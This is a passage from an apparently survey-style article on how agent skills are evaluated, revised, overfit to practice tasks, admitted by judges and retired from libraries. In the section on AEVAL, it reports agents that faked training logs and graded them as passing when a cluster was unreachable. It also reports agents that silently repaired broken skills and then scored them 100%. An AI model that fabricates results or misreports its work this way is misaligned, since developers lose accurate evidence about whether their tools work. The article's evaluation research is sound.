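Of the 25 tasks that improved at least once, only 10 improved in both evaluations, and 22 tasks changed category between the two. If each change were worth a full task and equally likely to go in either direction, chance would typically shift the average gain by about √22/85, or 5.5 points. This is a rough upper estimate because SkillsBench gives partial credit on some tasks. Still, it suggests that the gains of 10.24 and 9.96 were so close partly by luck, and that a difference of two or three points after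 one evaluation of this size is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Repeating an evaluation also helps distinguish real harm from noise. Six tasks got worse with CoEvoSkills in both evaluations, so those skills deserve inspection. With SkillEvolver, another revision method in the study, six tasks got worse in the first evaluation and three in the second, but no task got worse in both. SkillEvolver's paired gains were about 25 points in both evaluations, so skills that agents revise after failures can be very useful, at least on the tasks used to revise them.

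VISE revises a skill by comparing the code of its accompanying scripts with the written instructions and proposing edits where steps are missing or contradict the code. It has no access to the results of the task's tests. Liu and colleagues froze each revised skill, ran it three times per task, and compared it with skills that four other methods had revised without those results. Average success was 9.1 to 13.4 points higher with VISE, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs was 12.4 to 18.3 points higher.

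Running each task three times shows how reliably the agent solves it, which a single success rate cannot show. In one comparison, the agent solved 61.58% of tasks at least once, whether its skills were revised by VISE or by using reports of failed tests. It solved 67.0% of those tasks in all three runs with VISE's skills, compared with 40.4% with the skills based on test reports. This difference would matter to a user who depends on the agent every week.

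VISE measures gains against earlier versions of a skill rather than against having no skill. In the repeated evaluations, agents using skills written by Anthropic's Skill-Creator averaged 37.70, while agents with no skill averaged 41.70 on nearly the same tasks. A revision that raised the first average to 40 would improve the skill, but agents would still score slightly lower with it than without it. A benchmark for skill learning therefore needs both baselines.

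### When the agent repairs the skill during the test

Rerunning a test does not help if the agent changes the skill during a run. Suppose the spreadsheet checklist includes a step to run a script called recalc, but the script is named recalculate. After the first attempt fails, the agent finds the right name, corrects the checklist and produces a perfect workbook. A test that checks only the workbook will pass the checklist, even though the developer's version does not work.

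Anand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AEVAL*, call this self-correction bias. Their system tests skills at NVIDIA whenever a developer changes one. For a skill s, a test prompt x and the final state y that the agent leaves behind, they distinguish two quantities:

q*(s) = 1 if s works on the first attempt, unmodified, and 0 otherwise

q_naive(s) = 1 if y satisfies x, and 0 otherwise.

The bias occurs when q_naive(s) is 1 and q*(s) is 0. An agent that is better at debugging makes this more likely because it can get more broken skills working. In one case at NVIDIA, a skill failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent added the entry, ran the skill again and gave it a score of 100%. It had also seen the corrected output before it wrote the test's assertions, which are the statements that must hold for the skill to pass.

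A paired comparison catches only part of this problem. If the agent can do the task without the skill, the broken skill shows no gain, which correctly suggests that it is not worth installing. But if the rest of the skill contains useful guidance, the comparison measures the gain from the repaired version, even though the next user will receive the broken one.

The evaluator freezes the skill so that the agent can read it but not edit it. Someone writes the assertions before the run, based on what the skill is supposed to do. A grader that took no part in the run then decides whether each assertion held on the first attempt.

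Anand and colleagues use all of this except the freeze. Their agent may still edit the skill, but the grader fails any assertion that came true only because of an edit. They describe blocking write access to the skill's folder as a cleaner defence, but one of their own examples shows that it would not be enough by itself. They tested an image segmentation skill that gave the wrong names for three commands. The agent met an error, corrected the name in a script it had generated, and succeeded. Freezing the skill folder would not have prevented this, because the agent made the correction outside it. The grader caught it by reading the trajectory, which contained three errors on the first attempt and two corrections.

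The same system had to forbid invented results because agents had sometimes produced fake training logs and graded them as a pass when a computing cluster was unreachable. The agent now has to record the connection failure, which lets developers tell a defective skill from a broken environment.

The evidence for AEVAL is mostly a handful of cases from one company. In a comparison of two agents with three runs each, the grader wrote a new list of 10 to 18 assertions for every run, so the pass rates were not directly comparable. The graders also found the same underlying faults but disagreed about their severity, with one treating 41% of its suggested repairs as serious enough to block a change to the skill and the other 82%. A fixed list of assertions, stored with the skill and reused for every version, would remove the first problem.

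An evaluator can report both the final result and the first-attempt result. The final result matters to users, who need the workbook to be right and may not care whether the agent had to correct a name along the way. The first-attempt result is the better test of the skill itself, because an agent that starts from the broken version of the skill must make the same repair in every new session, and a weaker agent may not manage it.

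### What to record besides the score

Li's survey of skill libraries found that benchmarks often report only final performance, without recording how the library changed. A useful record includes at least the exact version of each skill and whether the agent opened it. SkillsBench publishes how often agents opened the skills and, for some models, the average cost of a run.

| Model and harness | Runs in which the agent opened a skill | Paired gain | Cost per run without and with skills |
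|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 99% | 19.7 points | $3.08 and $2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 84% | 8.4 points | $22.70 and $14.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 54% | 19.0 points | $0.84 and $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 46% | 4.1 points | $0.15 and $0.22 |

Opus 4.8 opened skills much more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gained less than half as much. Gemini passed 68.7% of the runs in which it opened a skill. Its overall rate of 52.8% implies that it passed about 34% of the others, almost exactly its rate when no skills were available. So the gain may have come almost entirely from runs in which Gemini opened a skill, although it may also have opened skills more often on tasks they suited. An agent can open a skill without following it, so the Skill-Use benchmark, described in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, separately examines whether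 agents trigger a skill, follow its procedure and respect its limits.

A benchmark should record the gain from each skill as well as from the whole collection. In SkillsBench, 64 of the 87 tasks come with more than one skill, so the paired gain on those tasks measures the combined effect of the set. An evaluator can remove one skill at a time and rerun the task, but this can understate the value of overlapping skills. If two spreadsheet skills both tell the agent to recalculate the workbook, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless unless they are removed together.

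Regressions need their own figure because gains on other tasks can hide them. Liu and colleagues split the average paired gain into improvement and loss, each averaged over all tasks. In the first evaluation of CoEvoSkills, the net gain of 10.24 points consisted of 17.14 points of improvement and 6.90 points of loss. In the second, improvement rose to 19.44 points and loss to 9.48, while the net gain stayed nearly the same. A developer who looked only at the net gain would miss the larger loss and the chance to find out which skills to repair or retire.

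Cost can affect whether a skill is worth keeping. Dividing the average cost of a run by the pass rate gives a rough cost per success. For Opus 4.8, skills lowered this from about $50 to $26. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they raised it from about $2.50 to $3.60, which may still be worthwhile if failures are expensive. These figures exclude the cost of creating the skill. An agent that develops a checklist over hundreds of practice runs needs to use it many times before the savings cover the cost of those runs.

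## Do skills improved on practice tasks help on new ones?

An agent that rewrites a skill after every failure will usually get better at the tasks it practises on. But the user needs a paired gain on held-out tasks, tasks that nobody used to write, edit or choose the skill. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured how much of the practice gain carries over.

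The study compared six ways of producing a skill, using the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B) and the same agent. In one, the model writes a skill once and never changes it. The other five revise the skill for up to 20 rounds. SkillGen contrasts successful and failed runs, Trace2Skill merges lessons from many runs, SkillOpt makes small edits to one document, EvoSkill maintains a set of skill folders, and GEPA keeps several competing versions of a text.

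The six benchmarks cover spreadsheet editing, bug fixing, health questions, scientific visualisation, R programming for clinical trials and R programming for bioinformatics. Most have 40 practice tasks, 20 validation tasks for choosing between versions of a skill, and 40 test tasks. The test tasks are of the same kind as the practice tasks but may come from other software projects or medical specialties. They stayed locked until the final skill had been chosen for every method.

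### Training gain, test gain and retention

Let a_train(s) be the agent's success rate on the practice tasks with skill s, a_test(s) its success rate on the test tasks, and ∅ the absence of a skill. In percentage points,

training gain: G_train(s) = 100[a_train(s) − a_train(∅)]

test gain: G_test(s) = 100[a_test(s) − a_test(∅)]

retention(s) = G_test(s) − G_train(s).

Retention is a difference, not a percentage. A retention of zero or more means the whole gain carried over, and −10 means the gain shrank by ten points. Piao and colleagues call a skill overfit if it improved on the practice tasks but has negative retention.

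Retention is a skill's gain on test tasks minus its gain on practice tasks. Each gain is measured against the agent's score without a skill, which corrects for test tasks being harder. On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet edits, SkillOpt's skill raised the agent's pass rate from 42.5% to 67.5% on practice tasks and from 27.5% to 40% on test tasks. The gain fell from 25 points to 12.5, so retention is −12.5 points.

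| SpreadsheetBench | Training gain | Validation gain | Test gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | 10.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| SkillGen | 12.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 | −7.5 |
| Trace2Skill | 12.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | −2.5 |
| SkillOpt | 25.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| EvoSkill | 17.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −15.0 |
| GEPA | 5.0 | 0.0 | −7.5 | −12.5 |

SkillOpt and GEPA have the same retention, but SkillOpt's skill has the highest test gain in the table, while GEPA's made the agent worse. Developers can use retention to judge how far to trust the practice score, but they should choose a skill by its test gain.

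Across six methods and six benchmarks, the skill improved performance on the practice tasks in 21 of 36 cases. On the test tasks, five of these 21 skills kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none.

Four of the five skills that kept their whole practice gain only just did so, by 0.4 points or less. With the fifth, EvoSkill's skill for clinical programming, the agent solved one extra task in practice and one in the test. Its retention is +3.4 only because one task is a larger share of the 17 test tasks than of the 40 practice tasks. The skill that the model wrote once also lost five points on both SpreadsheetBench and the bug-fixing benchmark, so a loss of that size can occur without repeated revision. The larger losses on SpreadsheetBench are stronger evidence of overfitting. With EvoSkill's skill, the agent solved seven more practice tasks than it did alone, but only one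 more test task.

In 10 of the 36 results, the agent did worse on the test tasks with the skill than without one. Overfitting explains few of these, because only two of the ten skills had improved the practice score. SkillOpt's final skill for R programming is an extreme case. The agent passed 15% of practice tasks and 25% of validation tasks with it, compared with 42.5% and 45% without it. A developer who compared these scores would have discarded the skill before any test.

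The unfamiliarity of the test tasks does not obviously explain where skills helped and where they hurt. Every skill helped on the health benchmark, where the test questions came from new specialties. The largest losses were on SpreadsheetBench, even though its practice and test tasks share the same types of operation. Piao and colleagues consider six benchmarks too few to draw a conclusion.

### Two edits from one run

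Piao and colleagues follow two edits that SkillOpt proposed while practising on the R programming tasks. In round 2, it added general checks, such as verifying that all required files exist and that tables have the right number of rows and columns. This raised the practice score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In round 9, it changed an instruction from creating summary files when required to always creating one. This raised the practice score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5.

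Choosing by practice score would have selected the harmful edit. But the scores gave little evidence for choosing either one, since each set had 40 tasks and the first edit gained one practice task while the second gained two.

The practice score was also biased in favor of edits, and more precise measurement would not remove this bias. SkillOpt writes its edits in response to failures on practice tasks, so those tasks are likely to include cases that an edit fixes but may include few that it harms. For example, the words "when required" matter only on tasks that don't need a summary file, so removing them would have little effect on the practice score if the practice set had few such tasks.

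Suppose a spreadsheet checklist is changed in the same way, from "add a summary sheet if the request asks for one" to "always add a summary sheet". Among 40 practice workbooks, the new rule fixes four where the agent had forgotten the sheet and spoils two where the user did not want one, a gain of 5 points. Among 40 new workbooks, it fixes one and spoils three, a loss of 5 points. These numbers are invented because Piao and colleagues do not report which tasks changed, but they show how the same rule can raise the score on practice tasks and lower it on new ones without any cheating.

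This overfitting differs from reward hacking because even a perfect verifier would have favoured the round 9 edit, so the remedy is to test on other tasks. The effect on the score is the same, though. If the practice score is the measured standard and success on new tasks is the true one, the round 9 edit raises the first and lowers the second, which is the reversal in Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking.

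The test results are uncertain. Even if the general checks fixed four test tasks and broke none, an edit with no real effect would do as well by chance in one of every 16 cases where four results changed. The two edits illustrate how overfitting can happen, but Piao and colleagues do not present them as evidence of how often it does.

Other overfit skills contained similar rules. One assumed every task had particular column names and an output file, and another applied a checklist to every task without saying when it was relevant. Piao and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could catch overfitting by reading a skill without seeing any results. The judge rated both of SkillOpt's edits as harmful, so it was wrong about the general checks. Across 45 edits, its predictions correlated at 0.39 with the actual test change on SpreadsheetBench and at about zero on the R programming tasks.

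The judge did better on finished skills. In 108 of 126 pairs, the skill it scored higher also had the higher test score. But 36 of those pairs include the guide from Piao and colleagues' own method, which had the best test score on every benchmark. On SpreadsheetBench, the judge also scored that guide far above the others. Without that guide, the judge did no better than chance on SpreadsheetBench, picking the better skill in 7 of the 14 pairs with different test scores.

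### Keeping a guide instead of a skill

Piao and colleagues conclude that the problem is what these methods store. If a skill includes column names from its practice workbooks, those names remain in the skill for every later task. Their alternative, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), stores only a guide to writing skills, which they call a metaskill.

The guide has six parts: reading a task, choosing tools, writing a procedure, checking the result, finding out what went wrong and fixing it. It never names a specific file or column. For each new task, the model reads the guide along with the task's files and documentation, and writes a skill for that task alone. The agent uses the skill once and discards it. In the spreadsheet example, "amounts are in column H" would go into the temporary skill, while the guide would contain something like "find out which column holds the amounts".

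The model still uses failures to revise the guide, tracing each one to the part that should have prevented it and rewriting only that part. It then runs the old and new guides on the same validation tasks and keeps the change only if the new guide fixes more than twice as many tasks as it breaks.

GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks. Its lead over the best existing method ranged from 4.3 points on health questions to 22.5 on bug fixing. On SpreadsheetBench, GSO passed 60% of test tasks and SkillOpt passed 40%, although SkillOpt had done better on the practice tasks.

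However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the idea, because GSO makes an extra model call for every test task, checks its own output and may retry once, while the other methods do none of this. Its guide also starts from a version written by people. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their result supports the method as a whole, not any one part of it.

Retention gives another reason to suspect that avoiding overfitting doesn't fully explain GSO's results. Avoiding overfitting would bring retention up to about zero, but GSO's was +20 on SpreadsheetBench, where it gained 12.5 points in practice and 32.5 on the test tasks. Harder test tasks may have left more room to improve, or the retry may have been especially useful there. Giving every method the same extra call and retry, and also running GSO with its original guide, would help separate these explanations. GSO can also overfit,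 as it did on the health questions, where it gained 18 points in practice and 12.8 on the test.

Writing a new skill for each task does not guarantee better performance. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own skills just before a task did worse than agents without skills, partly because they often did not open the skills they had written. GSO's agent, by contrast, always reads the skill before starting.

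### Which edits should a method keep?

A method that continues to store skills can still be more selective about its edits. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBoost*, generate several possible repairs for each group of failures and test the most promising on the full set of practice tasks. Let F be the share of tasks that an edit fixes and B the share that it breaks. SkillBoost accepts the edit only if

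F > B and B < ε,

where ε is a limit on how much an edit may break. In one case, an edit that expanded a rule from 87 to 150 lines fixed 20 spreadsheet tasks and broke 23. A method that looked only at previously failed tasks would have seen the 20 repairs and nothing else. When Lin and colleagues removed the full check in this way, test scores fell by 3.2 to 12.5 points across three models and two benchmarks.

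This rule guards against edits that fix some practice tasks while breaking others, but it doesn't prevent edits from hurting performance on new tasks. SkillOpt's round 9 edit would have met the first condition because it fixed more practice tasks than it broke.

Lin and colleagues report that SkillBoost's practice and test scores differ by less than four points in every case, while SkillOpt's test score is up to 26.7 points below its practice score. They do not subtract the gap the agent would have between practice and test tasks without a skill, and a small gap can also mean that a method learned less in practice. Where SkillOpt's gap was 26.7 points, their figures imply practice scores of 57.1% for SkillOpt and 34.3% for SkillBoost, but the test scores were 30.4% and 34.4%. SkillBoost was therefore 4 points better on new tasks, a much smaller advantage than the gaps suggest. Stronger evidence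 for SkillBoost is that it had the highest test score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark in the main comparison.

*SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) tests each edit to a skill only on the task that prompted it. When a weak "student" model fails a task, a stronger "teacher" model attempts the same task. Another agent compares the two trajectories and writes a correction to the skill. If the student then passes the task, the method accepts the correction. Otherwise it tries again, up to three times. A useless correction could pass this check by luck. A student that would pass on 30% of attempts anyway has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

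Shi and colleagues use the term "skill drift" for three kinds of damage that build up when a method repeatedly makes such local corrections.

- Case-specific drift moves a rule towards whichever case came last. A rule for reading numbers from documents first kept units, as in "10 mg", then dropped units that the question had already stated, and then changed again for currencies.
- Skill-bloat drift adds rules that are correct but tied to incidental details. A spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules, some of them about particular cells such as P6:Q6.
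- Destructive-update drift overwrites something useful. A later edit turned a worked method for calculating tiered bonuses into general advice to write executable code.

Case-specific drift most closely matches what Piao and colleagues measure as overfitting. A destructive update can also lower the score on old practice tasks, and SkillBoost's full check could detect that drop.

To limit drift, SKILL-KD records the reason for each edit and links it to the trajectories that prompted it. The agent that writes corrections can check this history before it changes a rule. With the history, the spreadsheet skill had 6 rules instead of 50, and the average test score across five benchmarks was 66.8% instead of 58.7%. Shorter skills don't fully explain the improvement, because on a mathematics benchmark the score doubled from 27.4% to 54.8% although the skill only shrank from five rules to four. Each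 score comes from a single evaluation run.

An edit can fix more tasks than it breaks just by luck. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a statistical test to SkillOpt's rule, which accepts any edit that raises the average validation score. The test uses only the tasks whose result changed, and computes the probability that an edit with no real benefit would do at least as well on them. The table applies the different rules to three invented edits, using a 5% threshold for SAGE and giving fixed and broken tasks equal weight.

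| Rule | Fixes 3, breaks 1 | Fixes 5, breaks 3 | Fixes 8, breaks 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| SkillBoost | Accept if within the limit | Accept if within the limit | Accept |
| GSO | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| SAGE | Reject (31% by chance) | Reject (36% by chance) | Accept (0.4% by chance) |

In experiments with four models and five benchmarks, SAGE raised SkillOpt's final score by an average of 8.7 points. A version that compared results task by task but had no significance test achieved 6.2 of those points, so most of the benefit came from detecting which tasks an edit made worse. A strict rule also rejects small, real improvements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test controls the error in a single comparison, while SAGE uses the same validation tasks repeatedly.

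### When a validation set becomes a practice set

A validation set gives independent evidence the first time a method uses it. If the method then reads the failed validation tasks and edits the skill to fix them, those tasks become practice tasks. Using only the scores has the same effect more slowly, because each decision to keep or reject an edit adapts the skill a little more to the validation tasks.

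Luck alone can produce a large apparent gain. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 20 validation tasks, and a method tries 20 edits that make no difference. The best of them will score about 70% on average, although the agent's true success rate is still 50%. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) therefore requires a validation set to be independent of the training data and to have enough tasks to keep random variation small. The SpreadsheetBench results show that 20 tasks can be unreliable. The skill written once had the highest validation gain in the table, at 20 points, but gained only 5 on the test.

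*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of luck from a problem specific to reusing evaluation data. Standard corrections for trying many candidates assume that nobody used the evaluation data to design them. That assumption fails in a learning loop, where results from earlier rounds influence later edits.

In the REUSE method, the system that proposes edits learns only whether each one was accepted, and sees no scores or details of individual tasks. REUSE also accounts for every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current round. With one candidate per round, for example, 969 different sequences could have produced three acceptances in 19 earlier rounds. REUSE therefore requires stronger evidence as a run goes on. It guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that all accepted changes are real improvements.

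Small validation sets have too few tasks to provide the guarantee. With one candidate per round, a 95% guarantee and half of the error allowance assigned to the acceptance test, the first edit would have to fix eight tasks and break none. An edit in round 20, after three earlier edits had been accepted, would have to fix at least 29 tasks, more than the 20 validation tasks in most of Piao and colleagues' benchmarks.

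Reusing an evaluation set may do little harm if the set is large. Sun and colleagues had a language model improve a program that classifies types of forest cover for 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates in each. A simple rule that always accepted the best-scoring improvement made about 390 changes in 30 runs, and 75 of these did not help on separate data. Yet the reused evaluation set of 2,000 examples overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 percentage points. The true improvement was about 7 points with both the simple rule and REUSE. The result may not carry over to long agent tasks, because the model was improving a classification program and not an agent's skill.

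*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a deliberate stress test in which a question-answering agent used the same 20 examples to propose changes to its harness and to decide which to keep. Its average score on those examples rose by 24.44 points, but its score on 100 test questions did not rise with it. Skill-learning experiments often have validation sets closer to 20 tasks than to 2,000, because agent tasks are expensive to build and run.

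*EvoSkill v2* (2026) observes that the danger of reusing a validation set is well known, but that researchers working on systems of this kind rarely check their own runs for it. One way to check is to save the skill after every round and run every saved version on locked test tasks after learning ends. When Piao and colleagues did this for SkillOpt and EvoSkill over 20 rounds, the test score rose along with the practice score on bug fixing and health questions, but lagged far behind it on SpreadsheetBench.

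## How do bad skills enter a library and stay there?

Overfit skills like those Piao and colleagues measured at least work on the tasks they came from, but a library can also store procedures that were wrong from the start. The most direct cause is a false pass, which leads the agent to learn from a failed run as if it had succeeded.

### How one false pass spreads

Suppose the agent has to total the amounts for each department in a workbook where each set of records ends with a subtotal row. It includes the subtotal in the sum, so each total is twice what it should be. An LLM judge finds a plausible figure for every department and passes the run.

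The agent then writes a skill: "To total a department, sum every number in its amount column." Some libraries test a new skill before admitting it. In *SkillMentor* (2026), for instance, one model writes a skill after another fails a task, and the model that failed retries the task with the skill. The skill enters the library only if its format is valid and the measured improvement exceeds 0.5. This test depends on how the second attempt is judged, and a judge that missed the double counting once could easily miss it again.

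Suppose the agent retrieves the skill for later tasks and uses it on ten workbooks. Six have no subtotal rows, and their totals come out right. The other four are wrong, but the judge passes three of them. The library now records nine successes in ten uses, when the true number is six.

Those nine passes count as evidence for the skill. If the library ranks skills by past success, it will retrieve this one more often. A more careful skill that leaves out subtotal rows could score at most one pass higher on the same ten workbooks, which would make the first hard to displace. Many systems also write and repair skills in response to failures, and a single recorded failure provides little basis for a repair.

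More runs may not expose the error. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that the test suites used as rewards for programming accept the same wrong programs every time they appear. Such persistent errors do not average out over many runs the way random errors tend to.

Repairing the verifier would not remove the skill either. The repaired verifier would fail new runs that double count, but the skill would keep its nine recorded successes until someone found and regraded the runs behind them.

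### Wrong lessons from correct verdicts

A bad skill can also come from a run that the verifier graded correctly, because the agent may misunderstand what went wrong. *SkillFlow* gives agents 166 tasks in 20 families. The tasks in a family share a workflow and get harder, and the agent starts each family with an empty library. After every task, it receives a description of what was missing or incorrect and can then add, revise or delete skills.

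In *SkillFlow*, an agent that had stored a wrong skill often repeated the mistake on later tasks in the same family. The paper suggests that models have difficulty abandoning their own earlier reasoning. The evidence from the runs is qualitative, so it does not show how often agents carry errors forward.

Learning from experience can lower a model's score. Of eleven models, six completed more tasks with their own libraries than without skills, four completed fewer and one completed the same number. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 104 tasks to 118. Three of the four declines were by a single task, which could easily be chance, but GPT 5.3 Codex fell from 87 tasks to 77. It wrote about one skill per task family and consulted stored skills on 85% of tasks, more than any other model. An error in one skill could have affected most of the tasks in its family, though the scores don't show whether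 this caused the decline.

Nearly every model could write a skill, but the models differed more in whether they could recognise a wrong one, repair it and do better afterwards. Opus 4.6 kept revising about one skill per family, while Qwen-Coder-Next wrote more than five per family and used stored skills on only 12% of tasks. A complete record did not substitute for revision, as Opus 4.6 completed 51% of tasks when given the full history of its earlier runs instead of skills, compared with 63% when given neither history nor skills.

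### Admission by a judge with no answer key

A reliable verifier could reject many wrong skills before they enter the library, but for some tasks the only available check is a reference-free judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask in *Competence, Not Accuracy* when such a judge can replace the verifier in deciding whether to accept a revised skill.

On one account, a judge with no reference answer, rubric or outside evidence has to solve the task itself. It then accepts answers that agree with its own and rejects those that don't, so it can evaluate answers no better than it can solve the task.

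Let c be the judge's competence, meaning the probability that it finds the correct answer while grading, and k the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, this happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Chen and colleagues measure how well the judge separates right from wrong by the AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

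AUC = ½[1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)].

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The formula gives more than 0.5 only if c > 1/k, so on four-option questions the judge must find the right answer more than a quarter of the time.

| Judge on four-option questions | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Competence 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.60 |
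| Competence 70% | 70% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Competence 40%, but half of the agent's wrong answers match the judge's | 40% | 50% | 0.45 |

The last row shows why passing the 1/k threshold is necessary but not sufficient. If the judge and the agent learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, and the judge will then approve them. In the spreadsheet example, a judge that also adds in the subtotal rows would confirm every doubled total.

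One objection is that checking is often easier than solving. For example, a judge can verify that department totals add up to a known grand total without working out how to classify each record. Chen and colleagues agree, and limit their claim to tasks with a single correct answer where the judge has no rubric or external evidence. The formula may therefore underrate a judge that writes a program to recompute the answer from source data, because that judge has external evidence.

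Their diagnostic tests a judge before it is used to select skills. During an ordinary optimisation run, a true verifier still determines which skills are accepted, while the candidate judge scores the same answers without affecting selection. The developers then compare the judge's scores with the verifier's verdicts. The judge is kept out of selection because it would change which skills survive, and therefore which answers it had to grade.

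The comparison must pair correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Otherwise, a judge could look good without reading the answers, by giving high scores to easy questions, where most answers are correct. The judge also needs the content of each answer. An early version of the test supplied only the letter of the chosen option, so the scores carried no information about correctness and the judge wrongly appeared useless.

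The developers also measure how often the judge can solve the tasks by itself, counting unanswered questions as failures. Chen and colleagues found that published benchmark accuracy overstates the relevant competence. It can leave out questions the model never answered, and the model may have seen the benchmark in training. Answering a question also differs from grading someone else's answer.

The judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but gave usable signals on factual questions and graduate-level science. Chen and colleagues then let judges decide which changes to accept. Judges that had failed the screen accepted changes that made the skill worse. One judge that had passed accepted no harmful changes, though it rejected some useful ones. This supports the screen, but one judge is weak evidence that passing it makes a judge safe. All of these tasks had checkable answers,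 so the result may not apply to reports or other open-ended work.

### Rewriting a skill without feedback

Some systems skip testing and let a model rewrite a skill to shorten it, correct it or adapt it to a new setting. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models each rewrite expert skills 30 times in a row. The models received only the current text, a one-sentence topic and an instruction to find problems and improve the skill, with no tasks to try it on and no feedback. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

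| SkillsBench, average of six models | Change in pass rate compared with the expert's skill |
|---|---|
| After 1 rewrite | −7.1 points |
| After 5 rewrites | −10.9 points |
| After 30 rewrites | −14.6 points |

After 30 rewrites, every model scored between 10.3 and 23.0 points lower with the rewritten skills than with the originals. On two question-answering benchmarks, the models did about as well with the rewritten skills as with no skill. On one of these, a test of medical calculations, average accuracy was 89.7% with the original skill, 81.1% without a skill and 78.7% with the rewritten one.

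Most maintenance is less harsh than thirty untested rewrites, but the first rewrite accounted for nearly half of the loss on SkillsBench. The loss recurred in every model and on all three benchmarks, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

To find out what the skills had lost, Guo and colleagues split each expert-written original into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and code blocks. They also had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. Items that appeared in all ten were ones the model readily produced by itself, while items that appeared in none had come only from the expert.

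After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten self-written skills survived, compared with 23.1% of the items found in none of them. In a spreadsheet skill, "check the totals before saving" would probably survive, while "amounts in brackets are refunds in this office" would be at risk. The text alone gives the rewriting model no way to identify the second rule as more valuable.

A language model judged which items had survived, so some judgments may be wrong. A second model repeated the judging on 20 tasks and found a similar gap. To test the cause, Guo and colleagues put lost items back. On SkillsBench, the items that only the expert had supplied restored most of the lost pass rate, about twice as much as the other lost items did.

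SkillDiff leaves the expert's wording unchanged. It marks the items that the model would not have written itself and adds a note asking the agent to include them in its plan. This raised the average pass rate on SkillsBench by 4.8 points over the original skill. However, the method requires a good original skill, and a library written entirely by the same model may have no expert knowledge to mark.

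### Retiring skills by their record

Since no admission test is perfect, a library also needs a way to remove bad skills. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) say "library drift" has occurred when an agent does worse with its accumulated skills than it would with none. Old skills crowd the search, and they can also mislead the agent without producing an error message. The agent just fails more often, as it would on a run of hard tasks.

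Their system, Ratchet, removes skills in two ways. It calculates a contribution score for each skill from the runs that used it:

contribution = (successes − failures)/uses.

The method retires any skill that has been used at least 100 times and has a contribution of −0.10 or lower, which corresponds to a success rate of 45% or less. It also limits the library to 50 active skills and removes the one with the lowest contribution when a new skill would exceed that limit.

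Zhang and colleagues tested Ratchet on short Python problems from the benchmark MBPP+. They discarded the problems that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in all five trial runs and drew 100 from the rest, using 60 for learning and 40 for testing. They graded the programs with fixed tests and averaged the results over three runs. The pass rate on the test problems rose from 0.258 to an average of 0.584 in the last ten of 100 rounds.

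They also changed one part of the system at a time. The gains below compare the last ten rounds with the first ten.

| Version | Gain in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | +0.328 |
| Writes skills but never gives them to the agent | +0.002 |
| Always uses the closest match, with no model to decline it | +0.077 |
| No guide to writing skills | +0.187 |
| Retires after 20 uses at a contribution of 0 or lower | −0.019 |
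| No merging of similar failure patterns | +0.374 |
| No check for duplicate skills | +0.363 |
| Limit of 100 skills instead of 50 | +0.317 |
| Regularly rewrites the guide | +0.372 |

The version that never used its skills shows that the gain did not come from repeating the test. The guide on how to write skills and the option to use no skill both contributed a lot. The two safeguards against duplicates did not help at this scale. Doubling the size limit barely changed the average gain, but the gain varied much more between runs.

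Harsh retirement left only two active skills because 20 uses are too few to judge a skill. A skill that truly succeeds 60% of the time has about a 24% chance of ten or fewer successes in 20 uses, which would remove it. Its chance of 45 or fewer successes in 100 uses is about 0.2%. All three runs declined, but the average loss of 0.019, which Zhang and colleagues describe as active harm, is less than one problem out of 40.

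The paper emphasizes retirement and the size limit, but no row in the table removes either one. The experiment shows that this combination of parts works and that hasty retirement does not. It does not measure how much drift would occur if the library kept everything.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a guaranteed limit on how far the expected pass rate can fall below the rate without skills. The limit is at least the retirement threshold plus a margin for sampling error, which with their settings is 0.10 plus about 0.20, or about 0.30. The agent's pass rate before it had skills was only 0.258, so on this benchmark the guarantee would allow the rate to fall to zero.

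The contribution score also ignores how the agent would have done without the skill. If a skill raises success on some very hard problems from 26% to 44%, its contribution is still −0.12, so Ratchet retires it. A useless skill that the agent happens to retrieve for easy problems can stay indefinitely.

Some agents clear out old skills without considering outcomes. According to Nous Research, a maintenance routine in the Hermes agent archives skills that have gone unused for a long time, and a model periodically reviews the library for duplicates and needed corrections. Disuse is easy to measure and needs no verifier. But the spreadsheet skill that double-counts subtotals would be used often, so only the review could catch it.

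### When false passes block retirement

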